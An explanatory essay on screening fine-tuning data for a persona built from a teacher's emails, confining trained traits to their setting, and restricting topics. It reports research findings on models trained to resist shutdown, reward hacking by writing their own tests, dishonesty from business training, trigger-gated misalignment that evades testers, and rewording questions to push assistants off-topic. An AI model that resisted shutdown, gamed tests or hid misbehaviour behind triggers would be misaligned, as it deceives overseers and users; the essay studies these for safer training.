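GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, scored 86% on the same datasets under the lenient rule and 57% under the strict one. Most of the difference came from answers that the trained model would resist shutdown, which was its usual prediction when it missed the intended behaviour. In the study, 67% of the datasets had that effect. Ye and colleagues suggest a mundane reason. Before fine-tuning, the model often answered questions about shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and fine-tuning made it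 more willing to engage with them.

Always answering "resists shutdown", without reading anything, would therefore have scored about 67%, more than the experts did. The strict scores better measure how much reading helps. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the experts' 21% becomes about 10 and the model's 57% about 51.

The participants took some care. They were more accurate when they felt more confident, and they opened additional examples in 35% of trials. But they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes per dataset, and someone who spent a day on each might have noticed more. On the other hand, they had help that a reader of real data would not have. They knew that every dataset had a side effect and had a list of the possibilities. The effects of natural-looking data were also harder to predict. Among similarly surprising datasets, participants scored 22 points above chance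 on the least natural and only 7 on the most natural.

### Small effects from an unusual sample

The collection does not show how often ordinary data has hidden effects, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that do. For one search method alone, they fine-tuned on about 190,000 datasets. There are clearly many natural-looking datasets with surprising effects, but the chance that a particular person's emails have such an effect is still unknown.

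Many of the effects are small, and some disappear when the researchers train on the same dataset again. Luck may be part of the reason. In a search this large, some datasets will pass because the model happened to produce a few odd replies, and the second-stage judge scored those same replies instead of new ones. But luck cannot account for most of the collection. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the intended behaviour in all five.

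All the datasets are synthetic and far smaller than those commercial developers use, and the tests cover only single replies. Ye and colleagues accept that a theory that explains their datasets may not explain accidental side effects in real training.

### The business training for Claude Opus 4.7

Training a commercial model has had a side effect of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

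Removing it also made Opus 4.8 less successful in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business. The model did not show the earlier misbehaviour, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. Anthropic is now working on training that improves business ability without the dishonesty.

The case matters because a developer with every reason to look for side effects had already released a model with this training. But the evidence is thin. Anthropic does not report how much the business training contributed to the dishonesty or how it traced the dishonesty to that training. The two versions may also differ in other ways, so their results in the simulation cannot isolate the effect. Ye and colleagues call this material a "dataset", which may mislead, because Anthropic describes training environments, in which a model acts and receives scores. Reading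 examples in advance would not have been enough to screen those environments.

### Measuring examples with persona vectors

A company with access to a model's activations can read each email and also measure how the model processes it. The measurement requires a persona vector for each trait. To find the vector for irritability, a researcher can average the model's activations over irritable replies and subtract the average over calm replies.

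The researcher then runs the model on a message and the teacher's reply to it, averages the activations over the reply, and projects the result onto the vector. If a is the averaged activation and v the vector, the score is a·v / |v|. A rude message may raise the score of any reply to it, so a fairer measure subtracts the score of the reply the model would have written. Suppose the activations had two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the teacher's reply gives (2, 1) and the model's own reply gives (1, 0.5), the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference of 1.0 suggests training on the teacher's reply would make the model more irritable.

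According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Runjin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that persona vectors can pick out fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular persona. *Concept Influence* combines the vectors with an older technique that uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour, and reports that the combination is more accurate.

Screening with persona vectors finds only the traits that someone has thought to look for. In one experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century, which few people would think to check for. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a vector for each trait. It averages the model's internal representations of a dataset, then adds that average to the model's activations as it answers questions, before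 it has been trained on the dataset. The changes in its answers are the forecast. Ordinary data changed the model's preferences much less than data with a hidden bias, as a useful screen requires. Someone still has to choose the questions, and neither method works on a commercial model whose activations the customer cannot see.

### Asking a model for a forecast

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen who led the persona-vector work) tested whether language models can predict the side effects of training from the training data alone. It used more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a failure, such as deception or flattery, more common. The questions covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

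To establish the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them for each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each containing one misaligned option. They asked every question 20 times. The correct answer was yes if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training, and by a larger margin than harmless training would cause. In the final test, which used stronger models and datasets that the forecasting system had not seen, about 22% of the correct answers were yes.

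Leading models that only read some examples and gave a probability did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues tested 17 of them using AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case where the answer is yes above a randomly chosen case where it is no. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 17 models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448.

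GPT-5.6 Sol, which beat the experts in the study by Ye and colleagues, was right on only 48.8% of a set of questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ye and colleagues asked which side effect a dataset has, and every dataset had at least one. Chen and colleagues asked whether a given side effect would occur, and some of their datasets were harmless. The teacher's company faces the second question, which is harder.

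A more structured system did better, with an AUROC of 0.801 and 69.7% accuracy on the balanced set. One model searched the whole dataset and reported any patterns that might corrupt the trained model. Another scored how coherently the data encouraged each failure, and the system used the highest of these scores as a measure of how broadly harmful the data was. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula for probabilities, combined both scores with how common the failure had been in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model already chose the misaligned option.

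Suppose it is equally accurate on yes and no answers. On 100 new questions with the same 22% share of yes answers, it would catch about 15 of the 22 real side effects and miss about 7. It would also raise about 24 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Its predictions are useful for deciding which datasets to examine first, but they cannot show that a dataset has no side effects.

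The result may not carry over to data like that of Ye and colleagues, which often contains no visible trace of the behaviour it induces. To make a dataset cause a failure, Chen and colleagues filled it with subtle examples of that failure or mixed such examples into ordinary data, and a close reader can find those examples.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from a set of 1,000 conversations. The conversations came from UltraChat, a public training collection, and had all passed a content check. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models gained the least misalignment when the data was filtered with forecasts, although an ordinary filter did equally well on one of them. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the misalignment score rose by 0.09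 after filtering and by 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. The forecasts may identify some of the harmful examples, but deleting them has not yet produced a clearly better model.

### Training a small model first

The company can train a small trial model on the data and observe how it behaves, instead of predicting its behavior from the text. Panza showed that this is affordable for a personal archive.

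The five extra models that Ye and colleagues trained, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, provide evidence about how well such a trial works. Of the side effects found in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 82% also appeared in the largest. For the nineteenth-century persona, 85% of the datasets worked in all five models, compared with 55% for drunk driving.

The side effects that were hardest to predict also carried over least reliably between models. When GPT-5.6 had identified the behaviour from the data, 84% of the datasets produced it in all five models, compared with 53% when all three versions had missed it. A trial is therefore least reliable for effects that a reader would overlook, which are the ones the company most needs it to detect.

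These figures also show only how many of the effects found in a small model appear in other models. The company still needs to know what share of the large model's effects the small one would have revealed, which this experiment did not measure. That share could be low, since a trial on a weaker model would have missed most of the harm from insecure code. So although a worrying trial result is a good reason to stop, a clean one is much weaker evidence that the data is safe.

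Seeing how weaker models behaved after training on a dataset also doesn't replace reading it. Chen and colleagues gave language models a table of such results, and the language models' forecasts were still worse than those of the structured system, which had no table.

### Screening the teacher's emails

These methods fail in different ways, and 4,000 emails are few enough for the company to use all of them. A reasonable procedure would be:

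1. Before anyone reads the emails, list the behaviours that would matter to the teacher and the people who will write to her persona, and write test prompts for each. Most prompts should give the persona an opportunity without asking for the behaviour. To test for impatience, for instance, a grandson could ask the same question twice. The list should include some less obvious possibilities, such as a persona that talks as if it were still the year of her oldest emails.

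2. Ask someone who knows her to read 300 emails chosen at random. If 1% of the collection is of some troubling kind, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With ten emails, it would be about 10%. The reader should look for habits that run through many emails as well as for single bad ones.

3. Have a strong language model read the whole collection, first predicting side effects freely and then rating each behaviour on the list. It should do the same for a comparison set of ordinary emails from other people, without knowing which set is which. If it raises as many alarms about those, its warnings about hers mean little.

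4. If the base model is open, score her replies with persona vectors for the listed traits and read the hundred with the highest scores.

5. Train a small model from the same family on her emails at least three times, with different random seeds (the numbers that set the order of examples and other chance details of training). Train it equally often on the comparison emails. Then put the test prompts to all of these models and to the untrained one. A behaviour that keeps returning after her emails, but not after the others, is probably an effect of her emails. One that appears in a single run calls for more runs, since real side effects can also come and go.

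6. If a side effect appears, remove or rewrite the emails that seem responsible and train the small model again. For comparison, train it on a version with the same number of emails removed at random. If that helps just as much, the company has not found the cause.

7. Write down a forecast for each behaviour before training the full model, and put the same prompts to the finished persona. The comparison will show the company how far to trust its screening for the next customer. A clean screen is a good enough reason to start training, but anything the company promises the teacher has to rest on tests of the persona itself.

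## Training a persona so that its traits stay in their setting

Suppose the screening shows that the teacher habitually corrects people's grammar in her emails. Her former pupils would miss this, but she doesn't want the persona to do it to a grandchild who writes about a bad day. If the company removes the corrections from the training set, the persona won't correct the pupils either. The company therefore has to train the persona to correct grammar only when it writes to former pupils.

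The obvious way to keep a trait in its setting is to label the setting. During training, the company could put a system prompt before each former pupil's message saying who is writing, and afterwards use that prompt only with former pupils. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's Nerdy personality in roughly this way, with a reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but one of the rewarded habits spread to conversations without that prompt.

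### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The habit was mentioning goblins, usually in metaphors. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 had become oddly familiar, OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

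The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of this, since it asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for replies that mentioned the creatures. Nobody had intended this, but a small difference in reward,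 repeated over many rounds of training, can turn an occasional joke into a habit.

That still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the Nerdy rate had gone from 1 in 100 replies to 3 in 100, a rate of 1 in 10,000 elsewhere would have become about 3 in 10,000. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the actual rates.) A habit that spreads like this is easy to miss because most of it stays where the trainer put it, and the increase elsewhere looks small unless someone compares it with the earlier rate.

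Reusing the model's own writing made the problem worse. Developers often use replies generated during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded replies mentioned goblins, so the next round of training taught the model to write about goblins with or without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

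OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit in Codex at once, and the company added an instruction against it to the standing prompt there.

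This is a company's account of its own product, and it lacks the decisive experiment of retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward. GPT-5.5 is still strong evidence that the habit was no longer tied to the prompt. The drop in GPT-5.4 is weaker evidence that the model itself was fixed, because removing a prompt that brings out a habit reduces the habit even if the model's parameters stay the same.

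### A default persona beneath the others

Habits trained under one prompt don't always spread to others, and it would help to predict which will. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without a system prompt, also influences the characters it plays under other prompts. In their model, if the training prompt brings out something close to the default, training changes what all the characters share, and the new behaviour appears everywhere. If the prompt brings out a more distant character, training mostly changes that character.

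A simple experiment suggested that a system prompt can override much of a model's trained default behavior, but not all of it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse anything that would meaningfully facilitate harm, the rate fell to 26.2%, whereas the original model with the same prompt accepted no harmful requests. They also tested the reverse, and a prompt telling the original model to accept everything raised its rate only to 76.1%.

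To test the theory more widely, Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The system prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", prompts describing an angel, a merchant or a cyborg, and a string of random characters.

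Before any training, they measured how close each prompt was to the default prompt. Under each prompt, they ran the model on 10,000 passages of web text and averaged its activations at the last token of the input. The persona distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this average and the one for the default prompt, taken over the middle layers. A distance of 0 means the two averages point in the same direction.

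After training, they measured narrowness by subtracting the average rate of the behaviour under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Qwen3-4B, trained to mention goblins as "a helpful assistant", did so in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and an average of 39.4% under others, so the narrowness was 16.6 points. It would have been 56 points if the model had mentioned goblins only under the training prompt.

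The further a prompt is from the default, the less the trained habit spreads. The paper's abstract states this relationship backwards. The correlation averaged 0.72 over the four behaviours for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlations are useful for choosing between prompts, but they differ between behaviours and leave much of the variation unexplained. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which of two prompts will better contain a habit, but not how far a given habit will spread.

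A correlation could also arise because unusual prompts differ from ordinary ones in some other way, so the researchers changed the distance directly. They took a prompt for a playful, nerdy mentor and trained the model to respond to web text under it exactly as it would with no prompt. This cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then trained the model to reward hack under the mentor prompt, the narrowness of that behaviour was about 0, compared with 18.5 points without the extra step. Narrowness also fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong answers, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblin mentions. In all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour tested, moving the prompt towards the default made behaviour later trained under it spread further.

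Zhao and colleagues also looked for where in the model a spreading habit resides. Chat software inserts the same short marker before each of the assistant's replies in every conversation. They replaced a trained model's activations at chosen tokens with those of the untrained model and checked whether the habit weakened. The replacement worked best at the system prompt's tokens in models whose habit stayed narrow, and at the shared marker in models whose habit had spread. For one model trained to hack rewards as "a helpful assistant", replacing the marker's activations in a single layer cut the rate from 72% to 46%. These results fit the theory well, since a habit that depends on something present in every conversation can appear in any of them.

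The theory does not yet fully explain the goblins that inspired it. The playful mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and its narrowness of 61.9 points means that a model trained to mention goblins under it hardly mentioned them elsewhere. ChatGPT, however, did mention them elsewhere. One likely reason is that OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, while this model had only one. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it under other prompts to agree with wrong answers, the narrowness of the second habit fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A model's earlier training therefore affects how well a prompt confines what the model learns next to its setting, and buyers of a base model rarely know how it was trained.

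### Holding the default still

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a trainer can try to keep the default as it was. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ trained model) under the default prompt

The second term is the kind of penalty Soligo and colleagues used to obtain their narrow solution, applied here to replies without a system prompt. The trainer doesn't have to know which behaviour might spread or which prompts to protect, because the penalty only compares the model with an earlier version of itself in one standard setting.

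With this penalty, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61.0% of replies under its training prompt, but the average under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. For reward hacking, that average fell from 69.5% to 10.7%, and in Llama-3.1-8B from 87.1% to 24.5%. A simpler version, which mixes some of the original model's own replies into the training data, worked about as well. With both versions, the traits still sometimes appeared under other prompts, and in Llama they did so often.

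The results were better in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model write its own test function and receive full marks if the function ran without an error. Ordinary training taught it to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. Even with a prompt that told it not to cheat, the rate was 53.6%. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, including the one used in training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is because the model has to find the trick before the reward can reinforce it, and the penalty makes finding it less likely. In fine-tuning, the training examples already contain the trick.

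A standard penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version under the training prompt also eliminated the cheating, but it prevented most of the learning. Averaged over the four prompts, the untrained model solved 39.5% of the problems, the model with the standard penalty 40.3%, and the model with the new penalty 44.2%, about the same as ordinary training. The new penalty's four-point advantage over the standard one is less certain than its effect on cheating, because there were only three training runs per method and results under a single prompt often varied by several points between runs.

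The penalty confines a habit without removing it, so testing can miss it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, each time with a fixed trigger in the system prompt, such as a particular date. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers in 28% to 49% of cases when the trigger was absent. With the penalty, that rate was below 5%, but the rate when the trigger was present stayed around 60% or higher. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have judged a model trained with the penalty far safer.

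The penalty would also keep the model's replies without a system prompt the same as the base model's, which the teacher may not want. The base model is a generic assistant by default, so if a software fault dropped the prompt, her grandson would get that assistant instead of the persona. The company could avoid this by training the persona first and then using it, rather than the base model, as the reference when training the grammar habit.

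### A line between two rates

A setting can be a subject area as well as a prompt. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the rate of a trait in the training domain predicts its rate in another. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other subjects, such as cooking and DIY repairs. They did the same for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), training on legal or medical questions.

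For each pair of subjects, the two rates lay close to a straight line once the researchers had put them on a different scale:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

p_in is the trait rate in the training domain, and p_out is the rate in the other subject. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The slope β measures how quickly p_out rises with p_in, and the intercept α sets p_out when p_in is 50%.

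For medical advice and DIY, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judge. The following example uses a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −1, which is made up for illustration. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time has z = 1, so its z for DIY is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, or a rate of 34%. To bring the DIY rate down to 10% (z = −1.28), the trainer would need a medical z of (−1.28 + 1) / 0.6 = −0.47, or a rate of 32%. If models stay on this line, the trainer can reduce the spread to DIY only by teaching the medical trait less well.

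Adjusting the usual training settings mostly moved models along the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the length of training and the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and varied its rank, which determines how complex the add-on can be. In the largest model, neither LoRA rank nor weight decay changed the slope for any subject by more than 0.13.

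The slope for unsafe advice did depend on which layers were trained. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models had 28 to 64. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With the assumed intercept of −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 60% of the time after early-layer training and 40% after late-layer training. Training the last three layers produced the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons of individual models.

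A lower slope does not always mean less spread, because the intercept can change too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of early-layer and late-layer models that showed the trait at almost the same rate in the training domain. Late-layer training reduced the rate outside that domain by a median of only 2 points across all pairs, but by a median of 28 points among pairs in which both models showed the trait at least half the time. So the method helps most with a trait that the trainer wants to teach thoroughly.

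The model was about as sycophantic on other subjects as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. Nobody has explained why the two traits differ, so the company can't tell in advance which one the grammar habit will resemble.

It also can't rely on a line fitted to someone else's model. The researchers fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had negative scores. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, which is far too large to support a promise about one reply in 1,000.

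The rates also depend heavily on the judge. On the same 500,000-plus replies, the main judge rated 25.4% unsafe, while the stricter scoring of Betley and colleagues gave 4.3%. The points fell near a line with both methods, but a line fitted with one judge can't be used to predict rates measured with another.

It would be more practical for the company to fit its own line. It could train the persona several times with different learning rates, and each time measure how often the persona corrects pupils' grammar and how often it corrects grandchildren's. If the points fall on a line, the company knows what it would gain by training less, and whether it needs a different method. This requires testing on messages from grandchildren, so the line doesn't help with settings nobody has thought of.

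### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the loss or the layers. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on the unchanged replies, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that training can keep a trait in its setting. The researchers rewrote the answers to a set of maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them, and the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. The same approach worked on broader traits. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", training on insecure code produced far less misalignment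 on other subjects, although the model still learned to write insecure code. The same prompt even reduced misalignment from training on the dataset of unpopular tastes.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The loss could explain this, because the pressure to raise each token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the pressure is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has raised the probability to 0.9, the pressure is only 0.1. The instruction doesn't make the capitals less surprising, so the model still learns those.

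If this is right, the instruction should protect only as far as the model obeys it before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions generally protected better if they brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model ignored the instructions, so its behaviour could not be used to predict which ones would work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the model had been trained to be safe and refused. Telling it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

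Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how well it protects the model. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected it well, while "respond as if" protected it much less. The trainer also has to know about the unwanted behaviour to name it in the prompt. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to write "mention goblins" into its training prompts before anyone had noticed the model mentioning them. Early results also suggested that the protection weakened with longer training in two of the four settings.

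Inoculation seems to work less well with reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on the programming problems with the loophole, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers and solved no more problems than the untrained model. They used a single instruction, and inoculation was a competitor to their own method, so a better prompt might have worked better.

Even where inoculation works, prompts can still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues elicited misaligned answers with various system prompts, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. Two of the six models tested by Wichers and colleagues became more willing to misbehave when asked. Inoculated traits also sometimes appear under unrelated prompts.

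Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute part of this leakage to inoculated models never seeing an example of good behaviour without the instruction. As a remedy, they pair a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one, with a variety of ordinary prompts, and keep the instruction for everything else. Only 5% of their data was clean, so they repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training.

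In all six experiments, this reduced leakage compared with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The advantage came only partly from repeating the clean examples, since it remained when inoculation repeated them just as often. Treating bad examples as clean increased leakage considerably, but treating clean examples as bad made little difference, so it is safer to leave a doubtful example out of the clean set. Models trained only on clean examples leaked even less, so that is the better choice when there are enough of them.

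An explicit request still brought out the unwanted trait, which is a serious weakness if nobody should ever see it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this by also pairing the instruction with some training replies that lacked the trait, and the trait weakened roughly in proportion to the share of such replies. They also tied the trait to a password, which an operator could delete from users' messages before they reach the model.

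For the teacher's grammar corrections, however, the company needs a trait that appears on request. It could train the model on her emails to pupils with the instruction "Correct the writer's grammar" and on her emails to her family with a range of ordinary prompts. The software would then add the instruction only when a pupil writes. Her family emails would serve as the clean examples, provided someone has checked that they contain no grammar corrections.

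### Training a character into the default

Some traits should hold in every setting. If the teacher wants her persona to be patient with everyone, the company has no reason to tie patience to a particular prompt. It can write or select patient replies on many subjects and train the model on them without any special instruction. Developers call this character training, and they use it to spread a trait across settings, which the other methods are meant to prevent.

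The persona hierarchy model predicts that such training will carry over to other prompts, and experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues trained models without a system prompt to mention goblins, and goblins then appeared in 40.2% of replies under three prompts not used in training. A trait in the default also survives instructions against it, as it did in the model that accepted harmful requests. This is an advantage over a system prompt if a user tries to provoke the persona into losing its patience. But if the company later decides that the persona is too patient with people who insult it, an instruction may not be enough to change this, and the company may have to train the model again. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5 suggests how long a correction can take to reach users.

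Character training can also make later habits harder to contain. In the goblin experiments, a model trained only under one specific prompt mentioned goblins under other prompts at a rate of 0.4%. When the same training followed an earlier round without a prompt, the rate under other prompts rose from 46.4% to 68.0%. Some of this increase may come from teaching the same habit twice, but agreement with wrong answers also spread further after the first round. If the company trains patience first and grammar corrections second, it should expect the corrections to reach more grandchildren than if it had skipped the patience training.

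The choice of what to reward deserves as much care as the order. A score for patience will also favour anything the judge model associates with patience, such as long replies or pet names. The company can check for this as OpenAI did, by comparing the scores of replies to the same message with and without a given feature. This takes little work and is best done before training, when a biased score has not yet changed the model. The company should also read any replies it plans to reuse as training examples, because a model can learn a habit from them even without the reward that first produced it.

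If the separation between pupils and grandchildren matters more to the teacher than the cost, the company can use software to enforce it instead of relying on the model. It could train one LoRA add-on on her emails to pupils and another on her emails to the family, and load whichever one fits the person writing. Training one add-on would not affect the other. Each could still have side effects of its own, the family one would have fewer emails to learn from, and the software would need to know who is at the keyboard.

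## Restricting the topics a persona will discuss

The persona must not discuss the family dispute with anyone, whereas it only has to avoid correcting the grammar of some of the people who write to it. The company can attempt to keep the dispute out of every conversation with a topic restriction, which is any measure meant to stop a persona from discussing a subject. From weakest to strongest, the options are an instruction in the system prompt, training the model to refuse, a filter on messages or replies, and a closed list of approved answers. Each option requires someone to decide first what counts as discussing the dispute.

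### What counts as a mention

Suppose the teacher fell out with her brother Peter over the sale of their mother's house, and they haven't spoken for 15 years. "What was the row about the house?" and "Why is Peter never here at Christmas?" are both questions about the dispute, although the second doesn't mention it.

Other questions can reveal the dispute indirectly. A granddaughter making an album might ask who came to the teacher's seventieth birthday party. Each name in an honest reply is harmless, but she could infer something about the dispute from Peter's absence.

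The dispute is also connected to other topics. The teacher learned to read in that house, and her brother Peter taught her to swim. If the ban covers the house and Peter, the persona can't discuss much of her childhood. If it covers only the dispute, a former pupil who has argued with her sister about a will may still get advice that plainly comes from the teacher's own experience.

A user can learn something even from a refusal. Suppose a grandson thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher and Peter have quarrelled. If they have, the restriction makes the persona decline 90% of questions about how she gets on with Peter, compared with only 2% if they haven't. By Bayes' rule, one refusal multiplies the odds of a quarrel by 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, raising them from 1:9 to 5:1, so he should now put the chance at about 83%.

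The persona would give away less if it declined to say how the teacher gets on with any relative, but then it couldn't tell a grandchild how much she loved her husband. Saying "Peter and I get on very well" would protect the secret better, but it would be a lie told in her name. Only the teacher can choose between these options. The company should record her choices as examples of replies she would and wouldn't allow, and have two people separately use them to judge the same few hundred replies. If the two people disagree about 5% of them, a claim that the persona mentions the dispute once in 1,000 replies means very little.

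### An instruction in the system prompt

The easiest restriction to apply is an instruction such as "Do not discuss how you get on with your relatives", which the company can add or remove in a minute. It makes unwanted replies less likely but doesn't rule any of them out. OpenAI's instruction against goblins was a restriction of this kind. The small model trained to accept harmful requests still accepted 26.2% of them when instructed to refuse. The wording matters too, because an instruction such as "Never mention that you and Peter fell out over the house" puts the secret in the model's context in every conversation, even if its training never included the quarrel.

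*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models keep to such instructions. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt set out what the assistant should and shouldn't handle, with examples and a standard reply for everything else. In English, each assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job and 3,351 exam questions that didn't. The researchers also had a language model reword the exam questions to resemble the assistant's usual work while still asking for the same information. A good assistant answers the questions about its job and refuses the exam questions in either form.

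| Model | Job questions answered | Plain exam questions refused | Reworded exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Lei and colleagues combine these rates into one score by averaging the two refusal rates, then taking the harmonic mean of that average and the share of job questions answered. For GPT-5 this is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or about 89. The score is correctly zero for a model that refuses everything, but 89 could give false reassurance, since GPT-5 answered more than a third of the reworded questions. Anyone relying on a persona to keep a secret therefore needs the separate rates.

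Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The differences between models are more useful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on plain questions but 36 points apart on reworded ones, so a company that tested only with plain questions would have thought they were interchangeable. Buyers can't rely on the name of a model family either. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 with 30 billion parameters refused 93.1% of reworded questions, while the ordinary version refused 24.0%. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version refused only 3.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary version. Even the best scores don't guarantee that a model will stay on topic, because Lei and colleagues got flagship models to answer a coding question outside their job after rewording it further.

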